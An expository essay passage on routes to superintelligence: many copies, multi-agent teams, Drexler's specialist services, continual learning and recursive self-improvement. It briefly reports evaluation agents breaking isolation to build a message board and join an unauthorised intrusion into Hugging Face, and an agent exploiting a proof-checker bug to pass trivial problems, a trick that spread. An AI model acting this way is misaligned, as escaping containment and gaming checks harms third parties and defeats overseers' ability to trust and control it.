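If a project would take one copy ten years, and 10 per cent of the work has to be done in sequence, ten copies would finish it about 5 times as fast, a hundred about 9 times, and ten thousand about 10 times. Ten thousand copies would do the nine years of divisible work in about eight hours, but the rest would still take a year, so using a million copies would save less than eight hours more.

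Faster copies help more. Steinhardt describes a way of spreading one copy's calculations over more chips, which makes it k² times as fast but cuts the machines' total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, the machines that ran 125 ordinary copies run a single copy 25 times as fast. If a company exchanged its 10,000 copies for 80 fast ones, its total output would fall to a fifth, but it would finish the project in about 16 days instead of a year.

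That works only if the year of sequential work consists of thinking. If it is a clinical trial, the company still waits a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this problem and for two others that economists have found in human research. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, and discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones. The paper's model implies that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. Growth of 25-fold a year would supply that in two years. Forethought also argues that slow fields need not hold back the average, because mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly while drug trials take as long as ever. This is a good argument about total progress, but it doesn't show that any particular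 drug would arrive sooner.

Steinhardt also guessed that a model in 2030 could do only several days of human-equivalent work before it got stuck and needed a reset or outside feedback. At five times human speed, somebody would have to check on each of the hundreds of thousands of copies every several hours.

### The same mistake ten thousand times

A group of people often does better than its individual members because the members make different errors. Suppose 1,001 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if they are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

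Real copies fall between these cases, because randomness in how they choose words and differences in their instructions lead them down different paths. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging numerical estimates from n copies is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{1}{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand copies together are about as accurate as ten independent estimators. Voting and averaging quickly remove the random part of the error but do not reduce the part the copies share.

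Copies of one model also share the same gaps in their skills, so they can't fill one another's gaps as people with different strengths can. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind about AI and firms, illustrates this with workers who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing. It rates a team by the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, which is low if either average is low. A team made up only of these coders rates 1.8, whatever its size. If half the team are instead writers with the opposite scores, it rates 5. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models, perhaps with different instructions, can gain from working together as diverse human groups do.

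An incident in July 2026 shows that having many agents isn't enough to correct a mistake. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software packages and used it to build a message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents organised themselves around false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them. They may have shared these beliefs because they were alike or because they communicated. The incident is also evidence that large groups of agents can already coordinate, though not, in this case, on their assigned work.

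### What happens when researchers add agents

Whether adding agents helps depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose findings Imas and colleagues cite, compared single agents with several kinds of team. On planning problems in which each step depends on the last, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent. On financial analysis, which splits easily into pieces, a team with a central coordinator did about 80 per cent better than one agent. Groups without coordination could amplify an early error as much as 17-fold.

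Cemri and colleagues, also in 2025, found that teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the system and the test. Common causes were agents working at cross purposes, information lost when one agent handed work to another, and poor checking. These figures come from older models and don't show whether one agent would have done better. Still, human offices have the same problems, and perfect copying was supposed to prevent at least the loss of information.

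A 2026 experiment found steadier gains, on mathematics. In an ordinary chain of agents, each waits for the one before it to finish. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a chain in which agents pass on each step of their reasoning as soon as they have written it, so the next agent can start at once. The test used chains of 2 to 64 agents, each writing between 2 and 64 steps, on problems from HMMT 2026, a competition for secondary-school students, with four runs of each combination. In theory, A agents writing S steps each should work faster than the same agents taking turns by this factor:

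$$\frac{A \times S}{S + A - 1}$$

The measured times followed this pattern. For 64 agents writing 64 steps each, the formula gives a 32-fold speed-up over agents taking turns, but less than twofold if each writes only two steps. The speed-up can't exceed the number of steps, however many agents join. A single agent writing 64 steps would still finish in about half the time the chain of 64 needs, so the reason to use a chain is accuracy.

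Accuracy rose with both the number of agents and the number of steps. With 64 agents, it was 68.2 per cent when the first agent decided how many steps to write, and 73.5 per cent when every agent wrote 64 steps. Running up to 16 whole chains side by side and taking a majority vote improved the answers further, but used correspondingly more compute. Contest problems suit these methods because each has one short answer, so agents can check one another's work and votes are easy to count.

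Extra computing power may still help more when it goes to a single agent. Imas and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ord and others in which adding agents gave roughly half the improvement of letting one agent reason for longer. They also cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs. OpenAI has run thousands of agents on open mathematical problems, and its researchers report that agents trained together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the job.

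Some designers are trying to fix this with shared memory. *AgentFugue* (2026) proposes a hub where agents working on the same problem record episodes of their reasoning, including dead ends, and look up what others have tried. No agent has a special role, and no central planner directs them. If this worked well, a thousand copies could avoid repeating each other's failed attempts.

### Competence and cooperation

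Imas and colleagues give the most precise account of what the many-copies picture requires. In their model, every person and every AI has a score for each productive skill and another for coordination, the ability to work well with others. Competence raises a firm's output by the same proportion at any size. Coordination determines what happens to output per worker as the firm grows. In a very large firm, output grows roughly as the number of workers raised to a power γ (gamma), which depends on who works there. They then define three kinds of AI:

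| Term | Exact condition | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Supercompetent | More competent than every human in every productive domain | The best human in each domain |
| Supercooperative | γ is above 1 for a firm made up only of copies of the AI, so output per copy grows without limit as the firm grows | A fixed threshold |
| Superintelligent | Dominates the convex hull of human capabilities | Every average profile that a human team could have |

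The convex hull is the set of all average profiles possible from mixing human workers in any proportions, with coordination included as one of the abilities. A team's average on any one ability can't exceed the score of its best member. Dominating the hull therefore means beating the best human at each ability, including coordination. An AI whose profile lies inside the hull counts as "minimal AGI".

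People who call a system superhuman rarely say whether they mean that one copy does better work than a person or that many copies do better work together. These definitions separate the two claims. If a company multiplies its copies by 10,000, output rises about 25,000-fold when γ is 1.1, but only about 4,000-fold when γ is 0.9. An AI with mediocre skills and a γ of 1.1 is the purest example of the many-copies picture because it would be supercooperative without being supercompetent, whereas Amodei's country needs both qualities.

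The opposite case is an AI that beats everyone at every task but coordinates only as well as an average person. In the paper's worked example, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the average coordination score of its members. At the human average of about 0.78, the best size is seven. The formula has no term for competence, so making each copy ten times as good at its work would not change that size. A score of 0.99 would raise it to 174, and a score of 1 would remove the limit. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is "a little 'ad hoc'", so the numbers only illustrate how competence and coordination differ.

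They give reasons to think that AI could cross the threshold. Human organisations suffer because people have limited attention, can't put everything they know into words, and have their own careers to look after. Copies of an AI can share their complete working state and pursue a common objective. Experiments with teams of agents suggest that current systems remain below the threshold, and Imas and colleagues interpret them that way, but none of those experiments measured γ. Measuring it would require giving groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand copies equally divisible work and checking whether output per copy rises as the group grows.

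The threshold for being supercooperative is absolute, so a system could meet it without coordinating better than people, or coordinate better than everyone and still fall short. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues also require an ASI to be supercooperative in their worked example, but not in their general definition. Under the general definition, a system could qualify as superintelligent and still work best in small teams. The report by Genewein and colleagues, which shares an author with that paper, Shane Legg, requires an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together.

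## A system assembled from many specialists

A collection of different systems can fill gaps in skill that copies of one model would all share. In the specialist picture of superintelligence, one system predicts protein shapes, another plans factories, and another looks for flaws in contracts. Each is superhuman only in its own narrow field, but together they cover so many fields that they can do almost any intellectual work better than people can. A chemical company already works a little like this, since no single employee could run its laboratories, accounts and machinery.

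### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed this picture in the most detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He started from what AI systems do for people, which is to provide services, and objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as an artificial mind with goals of its own. A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation system, for example, might translate better if it knew more history, psychology and chemistry than any person, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

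Research and development also consists of tasks, so if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks that AI researchers do. By 2017, software was already searching for better neural network designs, although people still had to define which designs it could consider. Eventually, building new services becomes a service too, which includes working out what a customer wants, proposing a design, asking about anything unclear, and then building, testing and upgrading the system. AI would help improve AI without any system having to rewrite itself.

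Drexler separates development from use. A translation system doesn't need to contain the machinery for building translation systems. A development centre can learn from the millions of miles that a fleet of self-driving cars drives each day, so a car doesn't have to learn from its own trips alone.

General ability then belongs to the whole collection, including the services that build services. In Drexler's name for the idea, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the "C" does the work of the "G" in AGI, according to his slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. To match requests with services, he suggests describing every task and every service by a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. A common measure of closeness between a task t and a service s is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

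$$\text{similarity}(t, s) = \frac{t \cdot s}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and is close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. Finding the vectors most similar to a given one is fast even in enormous collections. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor, and the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

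He pictures the services as tiles covering a floor of possible tasks. If a request falls in a gap, a system that specialises in training new services tries to fill it. If that fails, a slower and more expensive research system looks for new designs, training methods and data. The first customer has to wait while the new service is developed, after which it is available to later customers.

Matching requests to services is the easiest part. A bad product recommendation does a shop little harm, but using a service that only resembles the right one could do real harm. Most large requests also need many services in a sensible order, so the system needs a way to plan.

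### A request for a drug

Drexler discussed medical research in reply to Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. Soares had imagined a superintelligent system kidnapping people for experiments because somebody had told it to cure cancer. In Drexler's scheme, no component has such a broad task. His design for an engineering system and his account of medical research together suggest how cancer research might proceed.

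Suppose a group of hospitals asks for a drug against a bacterium that resists existing antibiotics. A conversational service discusses the request and writes an informal description. Another service turns this into a specification, under which the drug must kill the bacterium at a dose that spares kidney cells, work as a tablet and cost less than $50 a course. Project-management services divide the work by field. A chemistry service proposes molecules, others simulate what each would do in the body, and a scoring service compares the results with the specification. This loop might run millions of times before laboratory services make and test the best candidates. People supervise the spending, animal experiments and patient trials, as laws and hospital rules already require.

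Separately built systems would propose rival molecules, and critics would compete to find faults in the proposals. Drexler would give the critics no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it harder for them to start routinely approving the designers' work. Other services would predict people's likely objections so that human reviewers could concentrate on those.

The project can still fail at the start if nobody mentions that most of the patients are old and take blood thinners. Every service may then do its job correctly, and the drug may still cause bleeding. Simulator errors are another risk, because the more molecules the system tries, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one benefited from such an error. Laboratory tests should catch many of these cases, but slowly.

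Some problems are visible only to someone who knows about several parts of the project. A toxicology service may find a slight change in liver function, within normal limits, while a manufacturing service records a switch to a new solvent. Neither fact is alarming alone, but a human project leader who heard both might stop the trial. To catch the same problem, the specialists would have to pass on details that seem unimportant to them, or some coordinator would have to read everything.

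The people who approve the drug can also be misled. Drexler warns that competition for customers may lead developers to produce systems whose advice is appealing rather than good. A persuasive report could get a poor drug into trials even if every critic had done its work.

### A patchwork that nobody designed

Drexler mostly describes deliberate engineering. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since argued, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), that a similar system could form by accident. They call it patchwork AGI, a network of agents that can together do all the tasks people routinely do, although no single agent can. They focus mainly on how a network could reach the human level, but the same process could take it past that level.

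In their example, several agents produce a financial report. The first takes the request and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first writes the summary. Standard protocols for connecting agents and tools, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, could let agents find one another's skills without a human programmer arranging each link. Agents might also buy skills from each other.

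Cost is the main reason to expect a network of specialised models. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might be cheaper still. This explains why there might be many specialists, but it doesn't show that a network of them would outperform the best general model on the hardest problems, where customers would pay for quality.

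The number of connections also depends on how hard it is to fit agents into existing work. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to electricity, which made firms more productive only after they reorganised around it. If common standards made connecting agents nearly effortless, the network could grow very quickly. A better coordinating program could also suddenly make the network more capable, even if the agents did not improve.

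It might be hard to tell when a network of AI agents had become AGI, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. A network that includes skilled people can do what people do, so calling it AGI would be trivially true. The researchers would still count such a network as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work.

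Part of their case depends on single agents being weak, and that part has quickly become dated. When they wrote, most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate.

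### The argument that specialists will win

Yann LeCun and three co-authors go further than Tomašev and colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), arguing that specialists will be better as well as cheaper. They start from the claim that human intelligence isn't general. People, they argue, are good at what their ancestors needed, such as moving about and recognising things, and poor at much else. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because he is compared with other people, who are very bad at it, and an ordinary computer can beat him easily.

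Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had responded to an earlier version of this claim by arguing that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

Their case for specialised AI draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method does well by making assumptions that suit its problem. They add that a system with a fixed budget can spend all of it on one task or divide it among many. An AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry should therefore do worse on proteins than a specialist with the same budget.

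The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than this because it covers all possible problems, most of which have no useful pattern. The problems people care about have a great deal in common. Grammar, arithmetic and cause and effect matter in nearly every profession, so a system that learns them once doesn't have to divide its budget evenly among professions. The example of proteins and laundry favours specialisation because the two have so little in common, whereas contract law and tax law share much more.

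Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that the combined system might match the specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending protein and laundry tasks to different parts of its network. Drexler had made a similar point about a translation network with thousands of small "experts", which came to handle different aspects of language during training without anyone assigning them. Both examples show that dividing labour is useful, but not that the specialists have to be separate systems, since a customer would still see one general model.

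Another objection is the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat those built on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but distinguish building human knowledge into a system from focusing the system on one field. Developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein system, but the system may still do better if it works only on proteins.

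They propose a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. A system that learned every useful task quickly would itself be general, even if it built a separate specialist for each task. Such a system resembles Drexler's service for building services.

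### Why general models looked like a refutation

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Developers soon stopped training a new system from scratch for each language task and instead trained one large model on a broad mixture of text, then adapted it. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* presents this shift as the main thing his account missed. A model that can learn almost any job with a little extra training is general in much the same way as a person who changes careers.

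Drexler's 2023 review of his own report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, concedes part of this:

| Claim in 2019 | Drexler's view in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | One general technology can provide many services, though developers still adapt it to each |
| A single general agent is harder to explain and build than a set of services | Language models weaken this argument significantly, but not decisively |
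| General agents offer no compelling extra value | Still true, but they may be easier to build than he thought, and somebody probably will build them |
| Broad ability comes from coordinating narrower systems | Practical uses of language models still fit this |

Drexler's main reply is that generality makes specialisation easier. A company can use extra training or instructions to turn a general model into a cheaper and more reliable medical assistant or programmer. This is true, but it changes the theory. In 2019 the parts were different systems, and in the revised version they may be one model in different roles. They would share many of the same blind spots, as copies do. This matters for the drug project because Drexler had called diversity among AI systems essential to independent checks. He replies that developers can vary models through training and prompting, but a critic that differs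 from the designer only in its instructions is a weak safeguard.

Before GPT-2 appeared, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different problem in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that many complex tasks don't divide into separate pieces. While writing his reply to Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Running a company may be even harder to divide, because whom to hire depends on the strategy, which depends on rivals, regulators and existing staff.

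Ngo did not object to a system with parts, but he doubted that people could choose the parts and their connections as well as training could. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, combining them is more efficient.

Drexler partly answers Ngo's objection in his report. He argues that a complicated task has the same structure wherever it is done, so putting it inside one large network only hides that structure from the people who have to check it. This is a good reason to want separate services, but it doesn't show that they would perform as well as one large network, which is what Ngo questioned.

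The coordinator is the hardest part to keep narrow. To assign work on an unfamiliar problem, it needs broad knowledge of the world and has to follow plans that may run for years, so it may itself be the general mind that a system of specialists was meant to avoid. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the coordinator would also consist of bounded services. If so, they disagree about how well such a coordinator would compete with a unified one. Drexler has since treated coordination as one more speciality. According to the summary of a June 2025 Drexler essay in *AI Prospects*, "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". But a coordinator that specializes in handling every kind of problem is very hard to distinguish from a general model.

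Ngo and Drexler also disagreed about who would be in charge. Ngo expected companies to remove people wherever human involvement slowed the work, until even the chief executive had nothing left to do because they could no longer improve on the AI's strategy. The company might then give the system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous, but Drexler argues in his own report that leaders would have little reason to let it happen. Missile defence may require decisions too fast for people to make, but strategy usually leaves time for human judgment, and a system that can make an excellent decision can instead offer leaders several excellent options.

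### The products of 2026

AI products in 2026 have much of the structure that Drexler described, but general models do most of the jobs. A typical coding product gives a general model tools for searching files and running programs, and lets it start sub-agents to work on parts of a job. Some tools are specialists, such as a proof checker, which is extremely reliable at one thing and can do nothing else. The sub-agents are often the same model with narrower instructions.

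Systems that route requests between models often choose a model by price rather than by subject. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each request either to a fast general model or to a slower one that reasoned for longer. This fits the economic argument of Tomašev and colleagues better than a picture of separate experts in law, chemistry and finance.

Drexler sees these developments as support for his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with many components "have become dominant" and that coordinating them has become central. Even if so, we can't infer from their popularity which component supplies the ability. The best recent results in coding, hacking and mathematics came from general models. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists a narrower idea of his that may hold up better, that coordinated small models could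 beat large ones on narrow tasks.

### Evidence that would favour the specialists

Researchers could compare purpose-built systems with the newest general model in many fields, at equal cost. If the purpose-built systems kept their lead through several generations of general models, that would be strong evidence that specialisation has an advantage that scale doesn't remove. The fields would have to include some that overlap, such as contract law and tax law, because a separate system for an isolated field like protein prediction would still fit the single-model picture.

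Researchers could also learn more by altering a working drug-design system. They could replace all the specialists with one general model given different instructions, or keep the specialists and put a weaker model in charge of dividing the work. If the specialist picture is right, the first change should do serious damage and the second much less. If a weaker coordinator ruined the results, most of the general ability would have been in the coordinator.

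Tomašev and colleagues propose as a sign that a network solves problems none of its members can solve. This test needs a similar comparison, because a network of weak agents could pass it and still do worse than one strong model with the same tools and budget. The result would support the specialist approach only if the network outperformed the single model.

New tasks would also provide evidence. On Drexler's account, developers or their AI systems should often respond to an unfamiliar request by building a new component, so the first customer would have to wait. A general model would attempt the task immediately, using instructions and perhaps a few examples. If the new components usually performed much better than the general model, companies would have a reason to shift computing power from their largest general models to training many separate models.

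## A learner that keeps improving after it is built

A superintelligence might know very little at launch. In this picture, its power lies in how quickly it learns, so we could infer almost nothing about its abilities two years later from the skills it started with.

Developers train current models, freeze their parameters and release them. A released model can look things up and keep notes, but its parameters stay the same even after it does the same job a thousand times. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing old skills, and Genewein and colleagues count it among the clear practical weaknesses of today's models.

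### Sutskever's eager student

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described such a learner in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the term AGI has misled people, because by its standard a human is not an AGI. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they learn as they go. He imagines producing a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. After its release, it would learn on the job through a period of trial and error.

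Sutskever thinks this is possible mainly because people already do it. Like LeCun, he points to teenagers, who learn to drive quickly and without an instructor scoring every movement. Evolution may explain some of that, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination for hundreds of millions of years. But they did no programming and hardly any mathematics, and people learn those well too, so Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning. He thinks part of this method is a reliable internal sense of how well one is doing. Mathematics might draw on much older abilities, however, such as a sense of space, which would weaken the inference. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make people harder to match. He has ideas about the missing method but declined to discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them.

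As Patel described Sutskever's vision to him, a model that learns as well as a person would become functionally superintelligent even if nobody improved its design. Instances of the model would learn every job in the economy at the same time and merge what they had learned. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, but did not explain how the merging would work.

Merging may be the hardest part. Copies with identical parameters can average their updates, but a copy that has spent a year in a hospital no longer has the same parameters as one that has spent it in a law firm. Training a network on new material can also overwrite what it learned before. A company could instead collect records from every copy and train one model on all of them, but then the model would improve only as often as the company retrained it.

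Sutskever doesn't expect one model to do everything. He thinks competition will push companies into niches. One company's system, for example, might become so good at litigation through experience that rivals don't try to catch up. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could put an instance into every job. Sutskever called the argument valid but said his strong intuition went the other way. If he is right, the outcome would resemble Drexler's collection of specialists, except that the systems would differ because of their experience rather than their design. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2045.

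### Learning from results

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes in more detail where such a system's lessons would come from. David Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the field's founders. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can't produce discoveries people haven't made, and that any fixed method of generating extra training data soon produces data that is too easy for an improving system. Experience remains useful because the system can attempt harder things as it becomes more skilled.

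Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form software can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by attempting proofs and checking them with the software. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want systems to learn like this from the world at large, over streams of experience that last months or years. The reward would have to come from the results of the system's actions. If an expert reads a cake recipe and scores it, the system learns to write recipes that look good to experts. If people eat the cake and report whether they liked it, the system can find recipes that no expert would have picked. For a broad request such as "improve my fitness", a second network would choose which measurements to reward, perhaps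 heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and would adjust its choices based on how satisfied the user was.

A system may also learn to raise the measurement without doing what people wanted. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A step counter is much easier to fool than a proof checker, which is about as strict a test as exists.

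A learner also gets some kinds of experience much faster than others. A health system with a million users could observe a million people's sleep in one night, but it would have to wait years to find out whether its advice prevented heart disease.

### Why board games came first

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is the clearest case of a system that passed human ability without human examples. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its network looked at a position, suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search then tried sequences of moves and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaZero played against itself in this way and trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner. A better network improved the next search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero became superhuman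 at all three games, and Silver and Sutton credit it with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

Board games suit this method unusually well. The rules are complete, so a program can work out exactly what position follows from any move, and every game ends in an undisputed result. The learner plays against itself, so its opponent is always equally good and the games get harder at the right pace. Playing millions of games takes few resources, and losing does no harm. Similar methods also work in games with chance or hidden information, and have reached or passed human level at backgammon and poker.

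A business has almost none of these features. It can't replay a year with a different strategy, and its owners may disagree about whether the year went well. Silver and Sutton concede that game-playing systems never progressed to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Developers turned to human text, which let models handle a wider range of tasks but, in Silver and Sutton's view, took away their ability to discover things for themselves. The two believe that systems can now do both. So far the strongest evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

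### Three kinds of self-improvement

A learner that became good at AI research could start recursive self-improvement, the current name for the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* centers on this loop. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of it, each with a parallel in human history.

| Form | What improves | Human parallel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
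| Genetic | Code, network designs and chips | Genes | DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips |
| Memetic | Stored knowledge, such as proofs, software tools and training data | Culture | AlphaZero, whose design stayed fixed while it learned from its own games |
| Cooperative | Division of labour | Specialised jobs | Agents that save effort by specialising, then use the savings to run more agents |

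Human genes change slowly, so culture and division of labour account for most of what people have gained in recent millennia. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with every physics book at hand. AI developers can change a system's code in minutes, so better designs may matter more for AI than better genes have recently mattered for people.

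The memetic form needs some way to select good material, because models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stagnate or get worse. AlphaZero avoided this because its search produced better moves than the network alone. Language models may be able to do the same by reasoning for longer and keeping their best answers. The cooperative form is the most speculative, because most gains from today's groups of agents come from working in parallel, with little real specialisation.

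### How the same loop speeds up or fades

An intelligence explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each improvement helps with the next, but the next may also be harder to find.

Suppose that the first step in AI progress takes 12 months and that every step makes researchers 20 per cent more productive. What happens then depends on how much more work each step needs than the one before:

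| Extra work per step | Second step | Tenth step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 months | 5.5 months | 7 years |
| 20 per cent | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 30 per cent | 13 months | 25 months | 14.7 years |

AI helps researchers equally in every row. In the first row, the steps shrink so fast that, if nothing changed, an unlimited number of them would fit into 12 years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. In the last row, progress slows down despite AI's help.

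Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the balance as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here, a is how strongly an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain left after testing, review and other delays, and σ (sigma) is how fast research gets harder. Gains compound from one generation to the next if the ratio is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. On Burtsev's logarithmic scale, the table's rows have ratios of about 1.9, 1 and 0.7. A laboratory could raise its ratio without a more capable model, for example by checking AI-written changes faster.

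The ratio could change. If the extra work per step began at 10 per cent and rose by two percentage points each time, the steps would shorten to about nine months by the sixth, then lengthen to 13 months by the thirteenth. Burtsev expects this pattern within any one approach to AI as researchers use up its possibilities, although a new approach could start another period of acceleration.

He also shows that hiring more researchers or buying more computers can speed up progress without changing the ratio. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that the loop sustains itself. A loop whose ratio has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress for some time. Even in a very productive laboratory, the extra gain can't grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle, so a company that needs a year to build each model has a slower loop than one that needs three months.

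Laboratories also learn from one another. If two similar laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's methods and tools, the pair would have a ratio of 1.1. Their improvement would then sustain itself, although neither laboratory could sustain it alone.

In other industries, research has become much harder. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers off other work. That would solve a shortage of researchers, but experiments would still be limited because the new researchers would be competing for the same computers to run them.

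### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI has helped engineers since coding agents appeared suggest a figure of about 9 per cent, which is a ratio of roughly 0.6 on Burtsev's scale.

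This means that AI's help alone couldn't yet maintain the pace of progress. Progress needn't slow, though, because the calculation holds computing power and human staff constant, while companies keep adding both. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising, so the loop might pass the threshold soon.

The 9 per cent figure is rough because it rests on reports about engineers, and engineering is only part of research. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a researcher's week, even instantaneous coding would at most double their output. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its research, because researchers might still have to wait for experiments to finish.

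Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish automation from "automatability", the point at which AI can make improvements at least as good as those made by human researchers, at the same cost. A company could reach that point and still employ people, perhaps because of regulation. They ask AI companies to publish information that outsiders can't see: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research budgets among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances come from AI. The last would be the most direct measure, as long as someone other than the AI decided what counted as an advance.

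Even a strong self-improvement loop might make AI rapidly better at making AI training more efficient, and at the tests researchers use to measure that, without making it much better at fields like medicine or law. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from broad ones. Only an acceleration in broad capabilities would lead to superintelligence in the usual sense.

### The abstraction barrier

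A more basic doubt is whether systems trained on human concepts can form new ones. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has argued that computation alone can't form them, because someone who experiences the world must first turn it into symbols. In the DeepMind report, he and his co-authors call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. If it exists, a single model's superhuman results might come entirely from speed and memory.

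They illustrate it with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but it would also be true of anyone living then. Physicists needed more than two centuries of measurements to get from Newton to Einstein, and the imagined model can't measure anything. Demis Hassabis has suggested a fairer test, which is to give a system the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it arrives at general relativity. In 2025 he said no system could do this.

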